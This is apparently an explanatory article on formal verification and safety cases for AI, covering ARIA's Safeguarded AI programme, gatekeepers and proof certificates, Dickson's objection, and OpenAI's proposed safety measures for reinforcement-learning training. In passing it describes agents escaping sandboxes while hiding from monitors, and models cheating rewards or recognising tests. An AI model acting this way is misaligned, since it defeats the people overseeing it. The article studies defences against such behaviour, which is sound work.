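The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on similar ideas. Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann has since taken over. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, software that checks an AI system's proposals before letting any of them through.

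Suppose an AI system designs a controller that keeps a machine near its target temperature. Let $x$ be the difference from the target in degrees. Each minute, the controller halves the difference, but disturbances can add or remove up to one degree. If $x$ is between −2 and 2 now, halving brings it between −1 and 1, and the disturbance then leaves it between −2 and 2. So if the temperature starts within two degrees of the target, it stays within two degrees. A gatekeeper can check this argument quickly, however long the AI system took to find the controller.

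Real systems need more complicated arguments of this kind. Ammann suggests training a second network to serve as the *certificate*, the mathematical object that shows a controller is safe. In the temperature example, the certificate is the range from −2 to 2. A verifier must still check the trained certificate, which may be wrong, as some were in the 2026 verification competition.

ARIA has changed the programme substantially since 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for that work went to the programme's open-source tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also announced that ARIA had dropped plans for a second round of projects on physical systems.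 ARIA had hoped that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that events had proved this wrong.

Ammann now thinks it less likely that countries will agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme now focuses on using AI to produce verified software that can resist cyberattacks. As of December 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects in this area with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

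These changes show a weakness in the reply that developers can choose what to build, though none of the changes resulted from an impossibility theorem. One developer can decide to release only systems with a proof, but that decision doesn't restrict other developers.

The new direction also avoids the problem of networks that nobody designed. If a language model writes a firewall and a proof that the firewall blocks forbidden traffic, we can check the proof without understanding the model. In the interview about the change of plan, Dalrymple added that a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, since the model has to prove its code correct in every case. But the proof gives no assurance about anything else the model does.

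### Does the specification describe the world?

Andrew Dickson objected to this approach in a 2024 LessWrong post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof can only be about a mathematical model of the world, and that our models are too rough to give strong guarantees against most of the threats people worry about. For example, nobody has a model of the human body accurate enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. This objection doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

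Part of the answer is to prove something narrower. A laboratory could require a proof that its machine makes only molecules on an approved list. That proof needs a model of the machine but not of the human body, though someone still has to decide which molecules belong on the list. ARIA (2026) similarly defends its cybersecurity work by arguing that verified software wouldn't stop every kind of attack, but would remove some routes of attack and let defenders concentrate on the others.

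Engineers can also allow for errors in a model. If the disturbances in the temperature example might reach 1.5 degrees instead of one, the same argument shows that the difference stays within three degrees. Ammann's plan adds a monitor that checks whether observations still fit the model, and in some systems it also adds a backup controller that can take over when something goes wrong. The monitor can detect an unexpected disturbance only after it has begun, so the backup must be able to recover from whatever state the machine has reached by then.

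These replies work when people can say what to measure and how far it might vary, but they don't help much with a requirement such as "never cause serious harm" for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. She also lists unsolved non-mathematical problems, such as how the people affected should agree on an acceptable level of risk. A regulator who receives a proof also needs some way to know that it applies to the system in use.

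For general-purpose AI, Dickson's objection is therefore stronger than the one based on Rice's theorem. Under the theorem, developers can still choose a system that they can prove safe, but they can't simplify the world it will operate in.

### Safety cases instead of proofs

AI companies don't offer proofs that their most capable models are safe. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is "probably infeasible" and proposed *safety cases* instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them.

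A safety case can combine several kinds of argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A proof can support one step of such an argument, for example that a filter blocks every output its judge rejects. Other steps rely on tests, expert judgement or experience with earlier systems.

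The weak point is often how these steps fit together. Suppose tests suggest that a sandbox stops 99% of attempted escapes and a monitor catches 99% of escapes. If their failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if the skills that let an agent escape also help it hide from the monitor, the figure could be close to one in 100. Anthropic says that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, and such a bound depends on assumptions about how failures are related.

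In its post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

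The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the recommended measures. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. They should use checkpoints from the training runs to attack the sandboxes and find gaps. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can later edit them, and use a monitor that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deploying finished models.

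Most of these measures make harm less likely or easier to detect, without proving that it can't happen. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the measures would be enough, but thought carrying them out in full would greatly improve on current practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

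OpenAI has since proposed requiring every company to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"), the requirements for passing the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI left open who would enforce them.
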